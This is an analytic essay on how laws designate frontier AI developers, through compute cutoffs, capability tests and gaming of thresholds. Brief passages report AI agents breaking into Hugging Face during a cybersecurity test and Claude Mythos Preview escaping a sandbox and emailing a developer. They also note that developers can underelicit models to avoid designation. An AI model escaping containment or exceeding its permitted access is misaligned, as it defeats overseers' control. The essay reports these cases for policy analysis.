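Moving the cutoff works less well when some actors are better at manipulation than others. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse this case for actors that want high figures, such as borrowers with credit scores. The figure an actor reports is

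*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

Here *η* is the figure the actor would report if nothing depended on it, *γ* is the actor's skill at gaming, *m* is how easily anyone can manipulate the figure, and *β* is the weight the decision gives it. A high reported figure *x* can come from a high *η* or from skill at gaming, and the two become harder to tell apart as *β* grows.

In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, a naive decision maker sets the weight *β* at 1, which fits the data collected before anyone had a reason to game. Once actors respond, that weight is too high. If the decision maker keeps refitting the weight to new data, it settles at 0.7, where it fits the data. Frankel and Kartik show that the best weight is lower still, perhaps 0.6, because a lower weight reduces gaming and makes the figures more informative.

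In a simple case, most of the improvement comes from allowing for gaming at all. If *η* and *γ* vary independently and by the same amount, and *m* is 1, the average squared error is (1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴, where ignoring the figure gives an error of 1. The naive weight also gives an error of 1. The weight that agrees with the data, about 0.68, reduces the error to 0.32, and the best weight, about 0.59, reduces it to 0.29.

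The final step is also hard to sustain. With the weight at 0.6, the new data would support a weight of about 0.75, so officials would be tempted to raise it. If they kept adjusting the weight to fit new data, it would end up back at 0.7. Weights fixed in a statute may therefore work better than weights that an agency updates, at least until the measures go out of date.

The result depends on differences in gaming skill that obscure what the decision maker wants to know. If actors with a higher *η* always found it easier to raise their figures, the decision maker could infer the truth from the figures. The model also assumes that how an actor is treated changes gradually with its figure, whereas designation usually takes effect all at once at a single threshold, so the model fits tiered duties better than a single cutoff.

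The economist Ian Ball extended the model in 2020 to scores made from several measures, which actors can manipulate to different degrees. According to Frankel and Kartik, he also finds that, under certain conditions, the best rule responds less to every measure than refitting would suggest. The weight a law gives each measure should therefore depend on how easily actors can distort it as well as how well it predicts danger. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, could get less weight if developers can worsen it deliberately. Ball also considers having an intermediary calculate the score and pass only the total to the decision maker. Officials who saw only the total could not reweight the separate measures afterwards.

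### Keeping the weights secret

A regulator could also hide the weights it gives each measure, so that actors do not know which one to change. Frankel and Kartik cite several papers that support this kind of uncertainty. Braverman and Garg argue that partly random decisions can improve accuracy and reduce spending on manipulation, and Ederer, Holden and Meyer study how random reward schemes can reduce gaming by workers.

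How well secrecy works depends on how much the duties would cost the developer. Suppose failing one criterion costs $10 million, failing the other costs $2 million, and the regulator secretly tosses a coin to decide which to apply. The developer can pay $2 million for an even chance of avoiding the duties, or $12 million to be certain of avoiding them. If it cares only about expected cost, it will take the $2 million gamble whenever the duties would cost between $4 million and $20 million.

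If the duties cost $15 million, the secret test catches such developers half the time, while a published OR test would catch none of them because they could escape it for only $12 million. If the duties cost $8 million, the published OR test would catch all of them, as would a published threshold on the expensive measure, so secrecy makes things worse. A regulator whose measure is already expensive to escape gains little by hiding it unless the duties are very heavy.

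Keeping a rule secret doesn't end manipulation either. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) notes that people who cannot see the rule still try to improve their results. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021), actors who know only part of a scoring rule respond to their estimate of it. In one example with three measures, one group knows about the first and third and another knows about the second and third, so the two groups change different things. In AI regulation, large developers with experienced lawyers would probably estimate a hidden rule better than start-ups could, and everyone would learn more about the rule's weights from each published designation.

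Hidden weights also remove the predictability that makes a numerical test attractive, although this matters less when a score only selects whom to inspect.

### French firms at 50 employees

Researchers can partly measure how much actors will give up to stay outside a test. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates what these laws cost, using data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007.

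In one economic model, better managers run larger firms. If managerial ability varies smoothly, firm sizes should too. A costly rule that starts at 50 employees causes bunching, an excess of firms just below the cutoff, and leaves a shortage just above it. A firm that would otherwise have 52 employees may stop at 49, while one that would have 200 is unlikely to shrink that far. Researchers can use the size of the distortion to estimate how much firms will give up to avoid the rules. Firms that cross the cutoff also hire fewer people than they otherwise would, because the rule makes each worker more expensive.

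Garicano and colleagues estimate that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages are partly rigid, as in France, and 1.3% if wages can fall freely. Workers lose most, large firms lose somewhat less, and small firms gain. An earlier version of the paper, using data from 2002 to 2007, put the loss below 1% with flexible wages and above 5% with rigid ones. The estimate therefore depends heavily on assumptions about wages. It also excludes any benefit the laws bring to workers.

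Bunching below a threshold does not by itself show whether firms really stayed small. Some may have changed only their reported figures, as banks can do by trimming their balance sheets at the end of the year. Detecting bunching also requires many actors near the threshold. France has enough firms with about 50 employees to reveal a pattern, but a regulator watching a few dozen AI developers might see two just below a threshold and be unable to tell whether they were there on purpose or by chance.

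### Growth as a goal and compute as a cost

A compute threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute, which is an expense they already want to reduce. Dean Ball, who later wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* with Ramakrishnan, made this argument in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. American banking law regulates banks by size, which also distorts their behaviour, but companies generally want to grow, so they have a reason not to stay below a size threshold.

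The French evidence supports the first half of this argument, within limits. Firms near a size cutoff do hold back their growth when crossing it is expensive enough, so a size test can be gamed. But staying below the cutoff is cheap only for firms already close to it, and a company with $20 billion in revenue will not shrink below $500 million to avoid safety duties.

Some of Ball's evidence for the second half is weaker than it looks. Ball cites a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of the parameters, but such a model could still need as much compute if it were trained on enough extra data. Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year is better support. At that rate, matching a model that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 5 × 10^25 a year later, which is below a cutoff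 of 10^26.

The threshold probably adds little to this trend. Suppose a training run just above the cutoff costs $100 million and designation would cost the developer $1 million. Cutting compute by 10% saves $10 million with or without the law. Avoiding designation saves another $1 million, but only for a developer close enough to the cutoff to get below it. Most of the movement is therefore ordinary efficiency, which a regulator could not stop by tightening the rules on how developers count compute.

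A company that learns to train the same model with less compute may use what it saves to train a better one, and Ball acknowledges that frontier developers want to train on a massive scale. The projected rise in the number of models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP fits this pattern. Leading developers can therefore remain above a fixed compute threshold for years, while others stay below it and still reach the capabilities that once worried legislators.

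Requiring companies to meet both a size criterion and a compute threshold would not solve this problem, because a large company could still fall below the compute threshold by training more efficiently. Ball and Ramakrishnan's later proposal, to designate companies by their yearly spending on AI research and development, also relies on a cost that companies would like to reduce. But designation would be harder to avoid through efficient training, because the measure covers all of a company's AI research. A developer that saves $10 million on one training run and spends it on another experiment has the same research budget as before.

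## Training compute as the single threshold

EU and US rules use training compute as the main cutoff for advanced AI models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term for a risk of large-scale harm, if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

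### Estimating the compute of a training run

Developers can estimate training compute from two numbers that they choose in advance. One is the number of parameters, *N*, and the other is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, *D*. The usual approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

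Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's cutoff but less than two-fifths of California's, so EU law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California law does not count it as a frontier model. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would take 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below both cutoffs.

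Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models *N* counts only the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token needs about as much compute per token as a 50-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters.

Someone who doesn't know *N* and *D* can instead estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed it achieved. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, can perform 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 of these chips would need about 50 weeks to train Llama 3.1.

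Heim and Koessler prefer to count training compute based on the model itself. They acknowledge that the industry has no standard method, but argue that the details aren't critical while the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 20% disagreement equals about seven weeks of growth. That matters little for the industry as a whole, but it could decide whether a developer just below a cutoff has any duties.

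### What to include in the total

The formula covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained towards whatever scored well. The preamble of the EU's AI Act also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, which is training data written by an AI model. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

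Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is about pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large models they know of. Fine-tuning is also impractical to track, because other companies often fine-tune a model again after its release. Adding 14% to Llama 3.1's total gives 4.3 × 10^25, which doesn't change the model's status under either law. It would cross California's cutoff only if all later training took more than 1.6 times as much compute as pretraining.

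But the work done after pretraining can matter far more than its share of the compute suggests. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as multiplying the training compute by 5 to 20. For Llama 3.1, that would equal training with 1.9 × 10^26 to 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's cutoff.

Reinforcement learning has also become more important since they wrote. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. The index does not measure how much compute reinforcement learning uses, but the finding suggests that counting only pretraining compute omits a growing source of capability.

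Synthetic data raises a different accounting problem. Generating a token takes only about two operations per parameter, because the model runs forwards without updating its parameters. A model the size of Llama 3.1 would need about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 5 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of what Llama's own training took. But if the developer kept only one token in ten, obtaining 5 trillion usable tokens would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Llama's training. A developer that uses the same data for several models also has to decide whether to count all of this compute for each model or divide it among them. Reinforcement learning raises similar questions about the compute used for failed attempts and for any second model that grades them.

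A developer may also keep training an existing model and release the results as new versions. Suppose it spends 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the original and 2 × 10^25 on each of two updates. No single run reaches 10^26, but the second update brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

### The argument for compute and the objections to it

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argue only that compute is the best available measure for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Their reasons are that it tracks risk, developers know it early, outsiders can check it, and it mostly spares small companies.

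Training compute is linked to risk through a model's capabilities. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which models trained with more compute make smaller errors when predicting text. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. A more capable model is more dangerous if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. More people also come to rely on it, so its failures do more damage.

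The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned this link in 2024 and warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that her criticism oversimplifies the purpose of such thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they propose it only as a first filter and would rely partly on other rules to cover dangerous small models.

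Hooker's warning about obsolescence is harder to answer. Heim and Koessler expected more efficient training to weaken the link between compute and capability gradually. But Epoch AI later estimated that training efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer could match Llama 3.1 a year after its release with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's cutoff.

Research on training methods partly supports using compute as the threshold. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In its invented example, a new design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Where this holds, a developer with little compute cannot fully benefit from the leaders' methods, so compute still helps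 to tell strong developers from weak ones. But this finding does not support keeping the cutoff fixed at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, because the improvements help runs of that size most.

Developers can know their pretraining compute before they start, but reinforcement learning makes the total less certain because they may continue it for as long as the model keeps improving. They can usually still give an upper estimate, because they have to reserve chips in advance.

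Outsiders can check a developer's training compute because the companies that rent out computing power can see how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model. Converting chip-hours into operations still requires assumptions. An analyst who assumes that the chips ran at 60% of full speed will get twice the total of one who assumes 30%. The laws also count each operation equally, whereas American chip controls adjust for the length of the numbers. Since many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, an analyst who doesn't know which format the developer used could be wrong by another factor of two. If a developer has its own data centres, there is no outside provider to consult, so a regulator would have to inspect the developer's records.

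Compute also tracks cost, so a high cutoff spares developers that cannot afford large training runs. Heim and Koessler concede that this protection fades as computation gets cheaper, because developers with less money will cross a fixed cutoff. Efficient training can keep a rich company below the cutoff even if it could easily afford to comply with the regulation.

The limited claim is therefore strongest when designation brings limited duties. Heim and Koessler would require developers above a compute threshold to notify the government, test their models and assess the risks. They would also allow precautionary safety measures, if officials can lift them when they prove unnecessary. Other criteria, including capability tests, would determine what a developer must ultimately do.

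California may soon impose heavier duties. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations the governor released in November 2026, including mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment and a power to order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. Misclassifying a model by its training compute would do more harm under these duties than under a reporting rule.

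### How many models a cutoff covers

Officials' workload depends on how many models exceed the threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that number in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They started from the total supply of compute instead of projecting the count directly, because they expected compute to be easier to forecast and thought its supply would limit how many large models developers could train.

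Training compute grew 6.3-fold each year across 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 in an Epoch AI database. A separate analysis of chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips used for AI put the growth at 3.4-fold. Giving the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one produced a median of about 4.1-fold.

Kumar and Manning then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models, experiments and other uses. They also assumed that the largest model would use between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute.

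The forecast's last step divides the compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, the largest model in the database was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it accounted for about 90% of that year's training compute, or 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP. Subtracting Gemini Ultra leaves 7.2 × 10^25, enough for seven models of 10^25 or two of 3.6 × 10^25. The forecast assumes that future compute follows a similar distribution, and it draws models at random from each size range until they use up that range's compute. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible counts.

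| Cutoff | April 2025 estimate | Forecast, 90% interval | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 | 165 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 45 to 148 by the end of 2028 | 81 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | not given | 6 to 35 each year | 14 to 16 each year |

The figures for the two fixed cutoffs are cumulative, while those for the relative threshold are annual. The relative threshold's medians for 2025 through 2028 add up to about 60 models, far fewer than the 165 for one fixed cutoff but not much below the 81 for the other. Its main advantage for a regulator is a steady workload.

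The forecast counts models, not legal duties. Some of the models may be available only in China, and the EU's rules may not cover systems that generate only images or video. But a company that modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own. The database also leaves out models that are not notable, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high, especially for models well below the frontier.

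A public count for 2026 can test the forecast only roughly, because leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret and outsiders must estimate it. Those estimates have been too high for at least one developer, Anthropic. If other developers also build frontier models with smaller training runs, fewer models will exceed 10^26 than Kumar and Manning projected, even if the total supply of compute grows as they expected.

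### The disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and in many cases considerably fewer. These included some models that had advanced the frontier of AI capability. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, cites a clarification from McCandlish that the figure covers both pretraining and later stages, including reinforcement learning.

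Kaplan (2026) wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in reply to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories limit their pace according to pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. As 机器之心 reports, Kaplan expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

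According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish says that a cutoff of 10^26 FLOPs on its own can miss powerful models, and that progress may accelerate as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. McCandlish wants rules that also consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

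Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026, it has proposed lowering the cutoff for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. McCandlish considers that outcome reasonable. Publishing the figures also puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, which McCandlish judged acceptable because the issue had become too important for secrecy. The proposed rule would cover more of Anthropic's own models, so it is hard to dismiss as an attempt to burden competitors.

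The disclosure covers only "most" models. In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10^26. A single such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53. But duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a report at release, would not cover the models below the cutoff.

Nesov's own estimates show how hard it is to measure compute from outside. Nesov had estimated that the original training of the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. To reconcile this with the disclosure, Nesov considers a figure a quarter as large, partly by supposing that Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Inspectors with access to a company's records would do better, but analysts who rely on prices and chip specifications can place a model on the wrong side of the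 threshold.

The post raises a concern about international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since a frontier model may need less compute than the agreements' designers assumed. Nesov replies that the strength of this concern depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. The figures for Fable 5's compute and the efficiency gain are both guesses.

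McCandlish also argues that reliance on the 10^26 cutoff left a July 2026 incident outside regulation. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, likewise reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident. However, a law can miss an incident because it does not cover the model or because its duties do not extend to that kind of event, and lowering the cutoff helps only in the first case. The vetoed SB 1047 had the same 10^26 cutoff plus a cost condition, so it would also have missed a model below the cutoff.

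### A wrong number or a wrong measure

Legislators could conclude from the disclosure that 10^26 is the wrong number, or that training compute is the wrong measure. These conclusions are easy to confuse because either would explain why a powerful model might escape designation.

Suppose every developer's models become dangerous at 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A cutoff of 10^26 misses the dangerous models between those two figures, but lowering it to 4 × 10^25 fixes this. But if one developer trains so efficiently that its models become dangerous at 4 × 10^25, while another's become dangerous only at 4 × 10^26, a cutoff of 10^26 misses some of the first developer's dangerous models and covers some of the second's harmless ones. Lowering it to 4 × 10^25 catches all the dangerous models but covers even more harmless ones, so no single cutoff can classify both developers' models correctly.

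An efficiency improvement that all developers share therefore requires a new threshold, while large differences in efficiency between developers are evidence against using training compute as the measure. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves sixfold each year, but the evidence of large differences between developers is weaker. Anthropic believes that it is more efficient than its competitors, though McCandlish acknowledges that the company cannot see their figures. Gains from training after the first stage also vary, which suggests that two models with the same compute can differ considerably in capability.

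Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would address much of the immediate problem. It would align American state laws with the EU, which presumes that models above 10^25 pose systemic risk, a figure the European Commission can amend. A frontier Claude model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would fall outside SB 53's definition but within the EU's presumption. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, however, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

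A lower cutoff means more models to oversee. In April 2025, by estimates Kumar and Manning cite, lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 would have raised the number of covered models from 2 to about 30. For the end of 2028, their median estimates imply that the same change would only double the number. Anthropic's proposal would add fewer models than that, since it covers only large developers.

Efficiency aside, Heim and Koessler would raise the cutoff if experience showed that models just above it posed little risk, or if society became better at withstanding attacks and accidents. These reasons apply better to older capabilities, which officials have had time to study, than to models at the frontier.

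A relative compute threshold would not help, because it rises as training runs grow, when it would need to fall to cover more efficient models. For example, if a rule covers models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, a 10^27 FLOP run sets the cutoff at 10^26 FLOP. The rule would then exclude an efficient model trained with less than that, even if it were the most capable in the world.

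Another remedy is to adjust training compute for the efficiency of the training methods, which gives what researchers call effective compute. If a developer spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP with methods six times as efficient as those of a reference year, its effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk than plain compute, but much harder to measure. The regulator would need to know how much each new method improves efficiency. Developers know this best and have commercial reasons to keep it secret.

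The disclosure also affects the more modest use of compute as a first filter, because models that the filter misses are never examined further. A filter set at 10^26 now risks missing frontier models. A threshold of 10^25 may work for a while, if frontier models do not soon fall below that figure too.

A different flaw may be that the laws count only the compute used to train a single model. Kaplan remarked that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for research, and a developer that trains a frontier model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP may use many times that amount on the experiments that made such efficient training possible. A test of total research compute would include those experiments, as would Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of research spending, but neither test would identify which of a company's models were dangerous.

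Neither Anthropic nor Heim and Koessler would rely on compute alone indefinitely. Anthropic wants the lower cutoff now, along with attention to what models can do. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests if scaling laws stop holding and compute becomes a worse guide to risk.

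## Measured capability as the threshold

A capability threshold covers a model based on its test results, so a developer cannot avoid it merely by training efficiently. It also measures capability directly instead of using compute as a proxy, though capability is itself only a proxy for risk. But legislators have to specify which tests count, how hard testers must try to draw out the model's capabilities, and how much computing power the model may use during testing. Regulators and developers also can't determine whether a model meets the threshold until after it has been trained.

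### Which tests count

General benchmarks, which measure skills such as mathematics or programming, are cheap to run but go out of date. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a set of exam questions published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. A cutoff of 85% would have covered GPT-4 in 2023 but would not have distinguished it from its successors, while no model would have reached a cutoff of 95%.

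Tests of a specific danger come closer to measuring the property that the threshold is meant to capture. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes threat simulations, in which novices act out the main steps of, for example, a biological attack. Only some of the novices have access to the model, and the testers measure how much access raises the success rate.

A law could set a cutoff for that increase, but measuring it precisely is expensive because it takes many participants. Suppose 30% of the novices succeed with the model and 10% without it. With 20 people in each group, the increase of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 24 points. With 200 in each group, the margin is still about 8 points. Each simulation also covers only one danger. A law on severe harm in general would need several simulations and would apply if the cutoff were met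 in any of them, so their false positives would add up.

### How hard the testers try

A model's test results depend partly on elicitation, the tester's work of drawing out what the model can do. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes elicitation as improving the prompts, the tools and the scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent. A developer that wants to avoid designation has little reason to do this work well.

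Computing power at test time matters just as much. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested agents on cybersecurity tasks with different token budgets. It measured ability by a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A law that designated models with a horizon of at least 8 hours would therefore cover these models if they were tested with the larger budget, but not with the smaller one.

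The larger budget also changes comparisons between models. It raised one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a smaller gain than at the frontier. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A regulator that used the small budget would therefore underestimate both current ability and the speed of progress.

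A cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. These are the tasks that matter most for severe harm. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed an AISI simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Extra tokens help less where an agent cannot check its own work. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

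A statute could fix the budget at 50 million tokens, but as tokens become cheaper, attackers will be able to afford more tokens than the official test allows. A budget set in dollars would buy more tokens as prices fall. The statute could instead require testers to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising. AISI is developing a way to find this point, but the latest models' scores were still rising at budgets above 100 million tokens.

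Capability tests can leave a wide range of uncertainty. According to Understanding AI, the evaluation organisation METR gave an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cutoffs of 8 and 40 hours would both fall within that interval, so legislators would have to decide whether to use the central estimate or one of the ends. Using the upper end would miss fewer dangerous models but designate more harmless ones.

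### An answer that comes after training

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. A capability threshold for models therefore comes too late to trigger duties during training. The danger may also appear before anyone has a final score. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, Forrest (2026) recounts how testers at Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, to try to escape from a secure computing environment. The model escaped and then emailed one of its developers.

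Designating the developer would solve most of this problem. Once one of a company's models passed the cutoff, duties would apply to all of the company's later training runs. They would then come late only for each company's first model to pass the cutoff, though that model could be the one that matters.

Officials could also act on a forecast of capability. Apollo Research predicted agents' benchmark scores in two steps, first estimating a model's general rating from its release date and then its benchmark score from that rating. It made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. But a release date mostly reflects the industry's overall progress, so officials would learn little from such a forecast about an unusually efficient developer, the kind that a compute threshold misses.

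### How an index merges benchmarks

A capability index deals with outdated benchmarks by putting many of them on one scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary, explains that the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the standard form of that theory, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *α* is 1 and the capability is 2 points higher than the difficulty, it should score 88%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known results together. Not every model has to take every benchmark, so testers can replace a benchmark that has become too easy with a harder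 one and keep the same scale. A law could then keep the same cutoff when the tests changed.

The resulting single measure depends on a weighted score. Under the standard fitting method, two models that take the same equally long tests get the same capability estimate whenever their scores, weighted by each test's *α*, add up to the same total. Suppose an index gives equal weight to a programming test and a virology test. A model that scores 95% on programming and 35% on virology gets the same index value as one that scores 65% on both, although the second model is far more capable in virology.

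The weights also depend on how well each benchmark separates models in general. A benchmark can do that well and still have little to do with severe harm, which is the legislator's concern.

A law would also have to specify which version of the index applies. *Epoch AI*, a companion to the online summary, describes how Anthropic adapted the public index using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Scores from Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with the public ones. The public scores also have margins of error. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38, so it would be unclear whether the model met a cutoff of 155.

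### Within a year of the state of the art

Lawmakers can avoid choosing a fixed score by setting a relative threshold. A 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing defines the frontier as models within a year of the state of the art. A law could apply this definition by designating any developer whose best model performs at least as well as the best model from a year earlier.

Suppose the leader scores 100 on an index, a second developer, X, scores 90, and a third, Y, scores 80. The best score rises by 12 points a year, so the cutoff is 88, which covers the leader and X. If all three developers advance at the same rate, the definition never covers Y. After two years Y scores 104, more than the leader did at the start, and still has no duties, even if a system scoring 100 can cause severe harm.

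Designation also depends on how fast the field moves, even when X and Y stay the same number of points behind the leader. If everyone's progress doubles to 24 points a year, after one year the leader scores 124, the cutoff is 100, and Y is designated with a score of 104. If progress stops for a year, the cutoff rises to the leader's score of 100, and X loses its designation with a score of 90.

A definition based on time has one advantage over a fixed distance in points. If a rule covers everyone within 10 points of the leader, a sudden improvement by the leader can free its rivals from regulation the same day. Under the one-year rule, the new score becomes the cutoff only a year later, so developers can see it coming, provided the state of the art is public. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, and a regulator would have to decide whether such a model's score becomes the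 cutoff for everyone else a year later.

The definition makes sense for auditing, because experienced auditors are scarce and new risks tend to appear first among the leading developers. For a danger that begins at a known level of ability, legislators could add a fixed cutoff with OR, which would cover Y once it reached 100. The number of designated developers would then grow as the field advanced.

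### The executive order of June 2026

The United States has adopted a capability test, but the public cannot see its content. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models", which also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The test considers only cyber capabilities, so advanced capabilities in biology would not qualify a model.

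Designation has limited consequences. Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The framework is voluntary, and the relevant section of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence. Wrongly designating a model therefore places little burden on its developer, but any developer can avoid the process altogether by not taking part.

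As background, Forrest reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it could find weaknesses in software, including in every operating system. On 12 June, ten days after the order but before the new test existed, the Commerce Department used export-control rules to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two related models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them three days earlier. It could not reliably tell who was a foreign national, so it suspended access for everyone.

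The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

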